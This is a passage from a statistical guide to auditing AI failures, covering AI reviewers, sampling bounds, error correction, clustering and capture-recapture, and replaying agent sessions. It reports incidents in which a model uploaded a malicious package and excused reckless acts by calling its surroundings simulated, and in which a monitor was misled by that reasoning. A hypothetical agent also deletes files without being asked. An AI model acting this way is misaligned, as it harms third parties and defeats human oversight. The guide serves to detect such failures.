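The quality of each stage depends on two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of affected events that the stage flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaffected events that it flags. Suppose that a search covers *N* events, that a fraction *p* of them are affected, and that the two stages have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂. The search then produces

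- N · p · s₁ · s₂ true findings, and
- N · (1 − p) · f₁ · f₂ false alarms.

The auditor must measure s₂ and f₂ on events that have passed the first stage. Those events look more suspicious than average, so a reviewer that rarely errs on ordinary records may err more often on them.

Suppose hundreds of companies use the same AI agent to manage files, and a faulty update makes it occasionally delete files nobody asked it to delete. The exposed deployments have logs of 10 million sessions, 1,000 of which are affected. The auditor first filters for sessions that contain a deletion command. This keeps 95% of the affected sessions and 2% of the unaffected ones. The affected sessions it misses are those where the agent deleted files through a script. An AI model then reads each remaining session and judges whether the user wanted the deletion. It correctly flags 90% of the affected sessions it reads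 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Finally, people read every session the model flagged.

| Stage | Affected sessions left | Unaffected sessions left | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | 950 | 199,980 | 0.5% |
| After the AI reviewer | 855 | 2,000 | 30% |
| After people have read them | 855 | 0 | 100% |

The search finds 855 of the 1,000 affected sessions, and people have to read 2,855 sessions. Without the filter, an AI reviewer with the same error rates would flag 900 affected sessions and almost 100,000 unaffected ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This is because only one session in 10,000 is affected, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

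A looser filter finds more affected sessions but also produces more false alarms. If the auditor also lets through every session in which the agent ran a script, the filter might pass 99% of the affected sessions and 10% of the rest. The search would then find 891 affected sessions, 36 more than before, but people would have about 8,000 more false alarms to read. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the harm. It may not be for lost holiday photos, but it probably is for patient records.

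### Measuring what the search missed

In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know that there were 1,000 affected sessions. They see only the 855 confirmed cases and have to find out how many others the search missed. Reading more of the flagged sessions doesn't help, because it only reveals false alarms. For example, when Anthropic reviewed the contractor chats that had bypassed its bioweapon filters, staff reportedly read only transcripts that the model had already flagged, so their reading could not show how many dangerous conversations the model had missed.

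The auditor therefore needs people to label a random sample of the discarded sessions without seeing the AI reviewer's decisions. Two people should label the same sessions, at least at first, because the category may be less clear than it seems. If a user writes "tidy up this folder" and the agent deletes old drafts, the labellers need a written rule for deciding whether the user asked for the deletion.

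In the example, the AI reviewer discarded about 198,000 sessions, 95 of them affected. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about one affected session, which is enough to suggest a problem but not to measure it. The filter discarded about 9.8 million sessions, only 50 of them affected, so a random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none.

Even if a random sample of the discarded sessions contains no affected ones, the search may have missed many. If a fraction *p* of the discarded sessions are affected, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a clean sample the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*. For a sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%, or 14,700 of the 9.8 million discarded sessions, which is many times the 855 cases the search found. To lower the limit to 50 missed cases, people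 would have to label almost 590,000 sessions. The same problem affects Anthropic's wider search, whose first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. A clean sample of 3,000 from these would be compatible with as many as 472,000 missed cases.

When affected events are this rare, the auditor can also sample more heavily where missed cases are likely, such as among sessions that scored just below the AI reviewer's threshold, and then correct for the uneven sampling. Anthropic did something similar when it looked for training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of all episodes but were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, so Anthropic sampled from related groups of tasks and weighted the results.

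The auditor can also plant known cases. Running the faulty agent in a test environment might produce 200 sessions with unwanted deletions. If the search finds 171 of them, its sensitivity is 85.5%, give or take about five percentage points. This method takes far less labelling, but the planted cases resemble what the auditor already has in mind, so the search's sensitivity to real cases may be lower.

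Complaints provide a third check, because they reach the auditor independently of the search. If the companies' help desks recorded 40 confirmed reports of vanished files and the search flagged 34 of the corresponding sessions, that also suggests a sensitivity of about 85%. But people tend to report the deletions they notice, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the search finds deletions that nobody has noticed yet.

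### AI models as reviewers

A search of this size has to rely on AI models for most of the reading, and their mistakes may be systematic. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the first three incidents. The system has Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts afterwards, then applies a second filter. In the most serious of the three transcripts, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside machines had installed it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

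One per cent of this transcript's 1,881 actions is still about 19 flags, but an auditor might not investigate them, because long transcripts also collect false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a harmless transcript of 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of containing at least one flag. An auditor who investigated every transcript with a single flag would have to read most of the long ones. The threshold therefore has to be higher than one flag, which means that a transcript with only a few flags can go uninvestigated even if those flags are correct.

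Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. In the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor caught the attack only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from them alone. An auditor should therefore run the reviewer once with the reasoning and once without, and examine whatever either run flags.

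People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had so often referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation that included re-running parts of the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements.

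Reviewing the evidence in short, separate extracts may also help. Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the story it had built up in the preceding text interfered. A reviewer that sees short extracts is less exposed to that story, but it will miss harm that becomes apparent only over many steps.

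A reviewer's instructions also affect what it catches. Anthropic tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, Claude Code, on the same transcripts. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the one with the research model. Anthropic suspects that this transcript looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and they triggered almost at once when they could also read the opening instructions. They would catch every such incident but would probably also flag most harmless hacking exercises, so they are of little use for telling the two apart.

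Adding a second AI reviewer helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In the file-deletion example, the first reviewer missed 95 of the 950 affected sessions it read. If the second also misses 10% and its errors are independent, both will miss only about 10 sessions. If it misreads the same situations and so misses half of the 95, both will miss about 48. Models from different companies often share errors, so buying the second reviewer from another provider does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. The auditor can measure the overlap by running both reviewers on the hand-labelled and planted cases.

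Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check all of its AI graders' outputs by hand and that some graders may be badly designed or calibrated. It trusts comparisons between two conditions more than the absolute rate from any one grader, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both. An audit's count of affected events is an absolute figure, so it does not have this advantage. The auditor should correct the count using error rates measured on hand-labelled cases, and give the range of counts consistent with those rates.

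Finding a record that makes the judgement unnecessary is often better. In Anthropic's tests, a list of every outside address that the test machines contacted, kept by the network rather than the model, would have turned much of the search into a lookup. A reviewer would still have had to sort out the harmless connections, such as downloads of ordinary software, but would have started from what the machines did. The list would have included every connection, even when Claude believed it was in a simulation.

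## Estimating the damage from incomplete records

Even a careful search rarely finds every affected event, because the reviewer misses some cases and some deployments have no logs. The auditor can estimate the rest, but first has to decide what to count, because the same flaw can look trivial or widespread depending on the unit.

### Requests, users and hours

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, described a routing error affecting its model Claude Sonnet 4. From 5 August, some short requests went by mistake to servers configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens, and got worse replies. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

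| What Anthropic counted | Share misrouted | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 requests | 0.8% | At first, from 5 August |
| Sonnet 4 requests | 16% | Worst hour, on 31 August |
| Users of Claude Code, its coding product | About 30%, at least once | At any point in the incident |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% | At the peak, from 12 August |
| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | 27 August to 16 September |

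The share of users affected is much higher than the share of requests affected because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests, at random, produce a bad reply, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁵).

The errors were clustered because Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 10,000 users send 100 requests each, and 8,000 of the million requests are misrouted. If this happens at random, about 5,500 users get at least one bad reply, and few get more than three. If the errors come in runs of 20, at most 400 users are affected, but each gets at least 20 bad replies. An auditor who knew only that 0.8% of requests were misrouted could not tell which had happened.

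The figures for the two cloud platforms are also not directly comparable, since one is a peak and the other covers three weeks. None of the figures measures how many replies were noticeably worse. Complaints were not enough to determine that number, partly because two other bugs, one of them in a compiler, were degrading replies in the same weeks. An audit should therefore give separate counts of requests, users and deployments, each with its dates. Cloudflare's figure of 155, for example, counts responses, so it can't be used to tell how many customers' text leaked.

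### When a sample contains no affected events

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 sessions, chosen at random from 10 million, and finds none that the flaw affected. The 95% upper bound on the affected share is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of sessions read. This is the same limit used earlier for sessions that a search had discarded. Here it is 0.1%, so as many as 10,000 sessions may be affected. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

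The rule assumes that the sample is random, that the sessions are independent, and that the reader recognises every affected session. Veterinary scientists have the same difficulty when they declare a herd free from an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. If the reader recognises only a share *s* of the affected sessions, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* · *s*), so a reader who recognises half of them can exclude only totals above 20,000.

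An estimate based on a few affected sessions is still imprecise. If the sample of 3,000 contained three, the estimated total would be 10,000, with a 95% range of about 2,000 to 29,000.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for safety tests before release, and the same calculation applies to an audit. Suppose someone considers failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. After 520 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to 44%. If one test had failed, it should rise to 61%. If both rates were ten times lower, 520 clean tests would lower the probability only from 50% to 49%.

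Narrowing the population often helps more than enlarging the sample. Suppose the flaw can take effect only when the agent has permission to delete files and, according to the configuration logs, the agent had that permission in 200,000 of the 10 million sessions. The auditor can then draw all 3,000 sampled sessions from those 200,000. If none of the sampled sessions was affected, the upper limit on the number of affected sessions is only about 200.

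If the auditor samples suspicious sessions more heavily, each affected session in the sample counts as 1/π sessions, where π was its chance of selection. In the earlier file-deletion example, the AI reviewer had discarded about 198,000 sessions. Suppose 8,000 of these scored just below its threshold. The auditor reads 1,000 of the 8,000 and finds 10 affected sessions. Each counts as 8, so the estimate is 80. The auditor also reads 1,000 of the remaining 190,000 and finds none affected, which adds nothing to the estimate but up to 570 to the upper bound.

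Pinterest uses such weights every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It samples content with many views or a high risk score more often, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They also found that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a good reason not to use the number of complaints to measure how common a problem is.

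### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

When an AI model does the reading, its count includes false alarms and leaves out the cases it missed. Let θ be the true share of affected sessions, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share it flags is then

q = s · θ + f · (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI reviewers, using error rates measured on hand-labelled examples.

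Suppose a reviewer flags 3,000 of 100,000 sessions. On hand-labelled sessions, it caught 90% of the affected ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The corrected share of affected sessions is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 2.25%, which is about 2,250 sessions. But if the 1% comes from 10 false alarms among 1,000 unaffected sessions, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. This alone widens the estimate to between about 1,300 and 2,800 sessions.

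Correcting for classifier errors may hardly matter when a flaw is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, as having security vulnerabilities. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, but its missed vulnerabilities and false alarms almost cancelled out, giving a corrected figure of 26.5%. If only 1% of the skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 6.6%, more than six times the true share.

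As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the share flagged.

If people read every flagged session and remove the false alarms, the auditor only has to divide the number of confirmed sessions by the sensitivity. In the file-deletion example, 855 confirmed sessions and a measured sensitivity of 85.5% give an estimate of 1,000 affected sessions. Allowing for the margin of error in the sensitivity, the range is about 950 to 1,060.

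No correction can recover the true number of failures from a detector that never reacts to the flaw. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate were both zero, so the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge also read the conversations, but its assessments were not connected to the gate. In a set of 220 conversations that all passed the gate, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. An auditor who inherits such a system should read the judge's notes as well as the gate's verdicts.

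A detector that is only slightly better than guessing causes a similar problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share flagged shifts the estimate by ten percentage points.

The error rates must also hold for the sessions the auditor applies them to. A reviewer tested on English-language support chats may make more errors on sessions that use a hospital's abbreviations, so the labelled examples should come from many of the audited deployments.

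### Sessions from the same deployment

Sessions in one deployment have the same settings, tools and kinds of user, so if a shared flaw affects one session, it is usually more likely to affect the others. Reading 50 sessions from one deployment therefore provides less information than reading one session from each of 50 deployments.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between the groups. If ρ is 0, sessions in the same deployment are no more alike than any others, and if ρ is 1, they are all the same. For *n* sessions, with *m* from each deployment, the effective sample size is

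n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Suppose the 3,000 clean sessions came from 60 deployments, 50 from each, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor, called the *design effect*, is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 3,000 sessions are then equivalent to about 278 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 10,000 affected sessions to about 108,000.

Correlations of this size occur in AI outputs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With about 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Outputs from the same deployment may be more or less correlated than this, so the auditor should estimate the correlation from the audit's own data where possible.

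The 108,000 is only a rough guide when the sample contains no failures. The design effect describes how clustering widens the spread of an estimate, and Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for a clean sample as if it were a real sample size. She recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each deployment has its own failure rate, and which here gives a bound of about 46,000. But if the flaw affects either every session in a deployment or none, the sample counts as only 60 observations, and almost 5% of all deployments could be affected. The auditor also can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, and so has to take a value from a similar flaw or show the bound for several values.

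The best remedy is to spread the sample across more deployments. Reading 10 sessions from each of 300 deployments keeps the total at 3,000 but lowers the design effect to 2.8 and the rough bound to 28,000.

### Two incomplete lists of victims

When the logs are gone, auditors may still have lists of people who complained, asked for refunds or tried to repair the damage. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many victims appear on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second.

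Suppose that an AI agent deleted people's files. List A contains those who complained to their company's help desk, and list B those who asked the storage provider to restore files. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the share of list B that also appears on list A should match the share of all victims who appear on list A. With *a* people on list A, *b* on list B and *c* on both, the estimated total is

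N = a · b / c.

In practice, people who lost many files are more likely to join both lists. The table shows what happens if 200 people lost many files and half of them joined each list, while 800 lost a few and a tenth of them joined each.

| Victims | True number | List A | List B | Both lists | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost many files | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Lost a few files | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
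| Everyone together | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 58 | 559 |

The estimate from the combined lists is 44% too low, although the method works perfectly within each group. Errors are usually in this direction. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that public health lists often overlap more than independent lists would, which leads to underestimates. But if the storage provider restores people's files immediately, they may never contact the help desk, and the small overlap will make the estimate too high.

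An auditor who knows how much each person lost can estimate the two groups separately and add the results. *drpop* (2021), a software package for such estimates, similarly assumes only that two lists are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as location. Unrecorded characteristics can still bias the result.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, propose giving a range instead. For two lists, the estimated number of victims on neither is

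OR · (a − c) · (b − c) / c,

where OR, the *odds ratio*, is the odds of being on list A for people on list B, divided by the same odds for people not on list B. Independence means an odds ratio of 1. The auditor can't calculate the true value, because that would require knowing how many people are on neither list, but can often judge what is plausible. In the example, 302 people are on at least one list. If the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, the total is between 559 and about 1,070, a range that includes the true figure.

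Sun and colleagues developed the method to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. They list two other common assumptions, that nobody joins or leaves the population during the study and that everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Matching people correctly between the lists is just as important. If half of the 58 matches are missed because people used a different email address, the formula's estimate doubles.

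### From affected events to harm

An affected event may do no harm at all, so the auditor should sort events by severity before adding them up. For the file-deletion flaw, the classes might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Evidence outside the AI log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The agent deleted a duplicate | The remaining copy |
| Recoverable | A user restored the files in an hour | Backup records |
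| Costly | A photographer lost a paid commission | Invoices and correspondence |
| Serious | A clinic lost a record of a patient's allergy | Medical records |

The most serious class is usually the smallest, which makes it the hardest to estimate from a sample. If the auditor investigates 100 of the 855 confirmed deletions and finds no serious harm, the rest could still include about two dozen serious cases. It is better to check all 855 for signs of serious harm and use a sample only for the milder classes.

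Public incident databases can suggest kinds of harm to look for, but their totals do not measure how much harm occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that one well-known database includes near misses and sometimes combines related events into a single entry. It still treats the counts in such databases as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported.

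Harm also takes time to appear. A thief may wait a year before using leaked personal data, and other harms build up without any single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion are probably undercounted for this reason. For harms that do produce a dated event, auditors can use past cases to roughly correct the count. If 40% of the fraud after similar leaks surfaced within three months, 12 known cases at three months suggest a final total of about 30. The audit should include the date of its count and the date of the next one.

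### What would have happened without the flaw

Some of the harm that follows an affected event would have occurred anyway. People also delete files by mistake, and a bank that used a faulty AI system would have refused some of the same applicants if the system had worked. The damage due to the flaw is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it.

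A laboratory error in England shows how to estimate damage from incomplete records. From 2 September to 12 October 2021, one laboratory wrongly reported many positive COVID-19 tests as negative. Hounsome, Herr and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological impact of a large number of incorrect negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, could not tell which individual results were wrong, so they estimated the number from the share of the laboratory's tests that were positive, which was only 2.4%, compared with 11.3% elsewhere. Applying the average rate from the other laboratories gave about 33,000 wrong results. Adjusting for differences in age, test site, region and date raised the estimate to about 39,000.

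They then estimated the harm by comparing areas. How many samples an area sent to this laboratory depended on logistics and national demand, not on the local course of the epidemic, so they could match areas that sent more than 20% of their samples there with similar areas that sent less than 5%. Because the error had corrupted the laboratory tests, they used rapid tests for the comparison, which people mostly took at home or elsewhere outside the laboratory system.

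| Outcome in the most affected areas | Central estimate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra reported cases | 24,100 | 5,700 to 34,100 |
| Extra hospital admissions | 680 | −574 to 1,830 |
| Extra deaths | Just over 20 | −25 to 154 |

The ranges for admissions and deaths include zero, so this comparison alone does not establish that the error put anyone in hospital. Hounsome and colleagues argue that it almost certainly did, because some of their estimated 55,000 extra infections would be expected to lead to admissions. At a hospitalisation rate of 1%, there would be 550. This argument is convincing, but it relies on outside knowledge of the disease, and an auditor of a new kind of AI failure may have nothing comparable.

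An AI audit can use deployments that never installed the faulty version as a comparison group. In the earlier example of a leak between sessions, 250 deployments had installed the faulty update and 150 had not. Suppose that privacy complaints per 100,000 requests rose from 7 to 12 in the first group and from 6 to 8 in the second. The rise in the second group suggests that complaints in the first would have risen by 2 anyway, so the flaw accounts for the other 3. Over 2 million requests, that comes to 60 extra complaints.

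This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. For example, deployers that update promptly might have introduced a new complaints form in the same month. Harm can also spill over into the comparison group. Hounsome and colleagues suspect that infections spread to neighbouring areas, which would make their estimate too low.

The comparison also depends on a correct account of how the system was supposed to work. In May 2018, England's health secretary announced that as many as 450,000 women had missed their final invitation to breast screening because of a computer error. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that officials had relied on a 2013 document under which invitations should continue until a woman turned 71. The programme had never worked that way, and most of these women had already received their final screening about three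 years earlier. Officials had also applied the document retroactively to women due for screening as far back as 2009.

The first estimate, 206,000, came from only about 30% of screening centres. The figure of 450,000 included women who had moved away or died. Better data reduced it to 195,565 and then to about 122,000, and the review concluded that about 5,000 women had missed an invitation they should have received. The estimate of harm also fell. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported that 135 to 270 women might have had their lives shortened. By December, the official estimate was zero to 34, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018).

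An auditor of an AI system could make the same mistake by assuming that an outdated manual describes the intended behaviour. Before counting departures from a rule, it is worth asking the people who run the system whether it ever followed that rule.

### Deployments with no records

Suppose the file-deletion audit covers the 10 million sessions with logs, and companies without logs ran another 2 million. The auditor cannot assume that the rate was the same in both groups, because companies that keep no logs may also be slower to install repairs or less careful about what their agents can delete. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result in one population places no limit on the rate in another unless something links the two.

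Without any such link, anywhere from none to all of the 2 million sessions could have been affected. Other records can narrow this range. If the provider's billing data show that the agent used its file tools in only 30,000 of the sessions, the upper limit is 30,000. An assumption can narrow the range further. If the rate among the 2 million was at most three times the 1 in 10,000 estimated for the logged sessions, no more than about 600 were affected. The auditor should report both limits, because a reader may accept the billing data but not the assumption.

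### Reporting a range

The auditor can now put the parts together:

| Part of the estimate | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with logs | 950 | 1,060 | 855 confirmed cases; 171 of 200 planted cases found |
| Sessions without logs | 0 | 600 | Rate at most three times that in the logged sessions |
| Total | 950 | 1,660 | |

If the reader rejects the assumption about the rate, the upper limit is about 31,000. The range for the logged sessions also accounts only for sampling error in the test with planted cases. If real cases are harder to recognise than planted ones and the search found only 70% of them, the estimate for those sessions alone is about 1,220. Stating such alternatives separately is usually clearer than combining them into one very wide range.

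Adding up the low ends and the high ends is simple and cautious, but it can exaggerate the uncertainty due to chance, because the separate errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. A *bootstrap* can combine them more accurately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one when GPT-5.4 judged whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a new set of papers from the original set, allowing repeats, drew new values for GPT-5.4's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and recalculated the corrected share. The middle 95% of the results formed the range. An auditor can do the same with deployments in place of papers, which also accounts for clustering.

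The report should also include the raw numbers so that others can redo the calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and even that result was ambiguous. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. That is 1.2% of the prompts, but the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful is unknown.

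A provider that has to warn people should work from the high end of the range, since a missed warning may do more harm than an unnecessary one, but a claim about how much damage the flaw caused should use the low end. England's health secretary chose the highest available figure so that no woman would be overlooked. The review accepted that he acted correctly on the advice he received, but found that the overstated figure caused needless distress and that worried callers overwhelmed the screening units' staff.

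## Re-running the system to establish the cause

The estimates so far have assumed that the flaw caused the bad outputs. That is reasonable for the Cloudflare leak, where every affected reply followed an overlong prompt, but less so for an agent that deletes files, because agents sometimes do that without any flaw. The auditor can test the assumption with a *replay*, running a recorded input again on the same or a corrected system to see whether the behaviour recurs. AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, so a single replay is rarely enough, and the auditor usually has to compare how often the behaviour occurs under different conditions.

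### What a faithful replay needs

| What to match | Where the auditor may find it | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Hash in the log; provider's archive | The auditor tests a different model |
| System prompt | Assembled input | An instruction that contributed to the behaviour is missing |
| Retrieved documents | Assembled input; dated copy of the store | A false document may have gone |
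| Tool replies | Saved tool calls | A live tool returns today's data |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Log entry | The model chooses its words more or less randomly than before |
| Hardware and serving software | Routing field; configuration history | A flaw specific to one type of chip disappears |
| Batch composition | Times and machines of all requests | The other requests may have affected the output |

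The trigger condition sometimes includes the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. In the hospital example, the leak happened only when there were two very long inputs in the same second. If the auditor replayed the discharge letter alone, it would come out correctly every time, even on the faulty version.

Tools need particular care because a replayed agent might delete files or send a payment a second time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives recorded replies. The controlled replay is safer, but the agent may make a call it did not make the first time, so there is no recorded reply to give it. The auditor has to decide in advance how to handle such calls, for example by ending the run or letting another model invent a reply.

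*Chronicle* (2026) describes a mixed approach that runs new code at chosen steps and takes everything else from the record. When its developers replayed six recorded failures entirely from the record, each came out identical 20 times in a row. A full replay can reveal an error in the code around the model, but not why the model answered as it did, because the model never runs. It also requires a thorough record, which according to *Repair or Resample?* (2026) must include every model response, tool reply, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the system's state.

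Some of that state is easy to overlook. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the saved code from 71 failed tasks in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps. They reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results in 42 cases using the declared settings, and in 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the 26 additional cases had differed only in printed text, such as the expiry details of login tokens, so a strict comparison can reject a replay that is good enough for the auditor's purpose.

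An auditor can also wrongly conclude that two replays are in the same state. In one case, two replays matched on everything that Liu and Lu had checked, but the same password-reset request then wrote different data in each because their random-number generators had reached different points. An auditor who continues a replay beyond the end of the record should expect such differences.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

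A model scores every possible next token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring one, so the same input should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

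This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. On AI chips, the order depends partly on how many requests are processed together. When there are few, the chip splits each sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, and when there are many, one core does the whole sum. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

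The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The batch there was a single request, and the variation came from the chip maker's software. Every later token builds on the changed one, so the texts quickly diverge. For an agent, one changed token can change an action. In the same paper, 2 of 188 requests led to a different function call when only the other requests in the batch changed.

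Agents vary much more at ordinary settings. Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifty made-up data problems from a financial firm, three times each, at the provider's default temperature. The model reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, it quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. The auditor should therefore define what counts as a recurrence before starting. For the file-deletion flaw, a recurrence would be the deletion of a file the user wanted to keep, whatever the agent did beforehand.

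### What deterministic inference achieves and costs

Engineers can remove the variation due to batching by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies were identical. However, the change slows the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74%.

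Newer methods add less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and discards any output that does not match, so only the requests that need repeatability incur the overhead. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324% over the fixed-order approach. BlockLock keeps the batch's dimensions constant for one protected request, and one of its two modes suits auditors re-running a single request.

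Inference software described as "deterministic" may reproduce results only under limited conditions. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every type of test. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on a single chip and its guarantee does not cover a change of hardware or compiler version.

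A repeatable mode helps an audit most if the deployer already had it on when the event happened. If the auditor switches it on afterwards, the replays will match each other but may not match the original output. Switching it on afterwards may also hide a flaw that depends on the batch. The auditor still has to vary the random seed, because repeating one run exactly will not reveal that the model behaves badly in, for example, a quarter of runs.

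### Comparing rates

Suppose the faulty update to the file-managing agent changed both the model and the system prompt. In one recorded session, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder and it deleted her drafts. The auditor restores a copy of the folder and replays the request 200 times with each combination of old and new model and system prompt.

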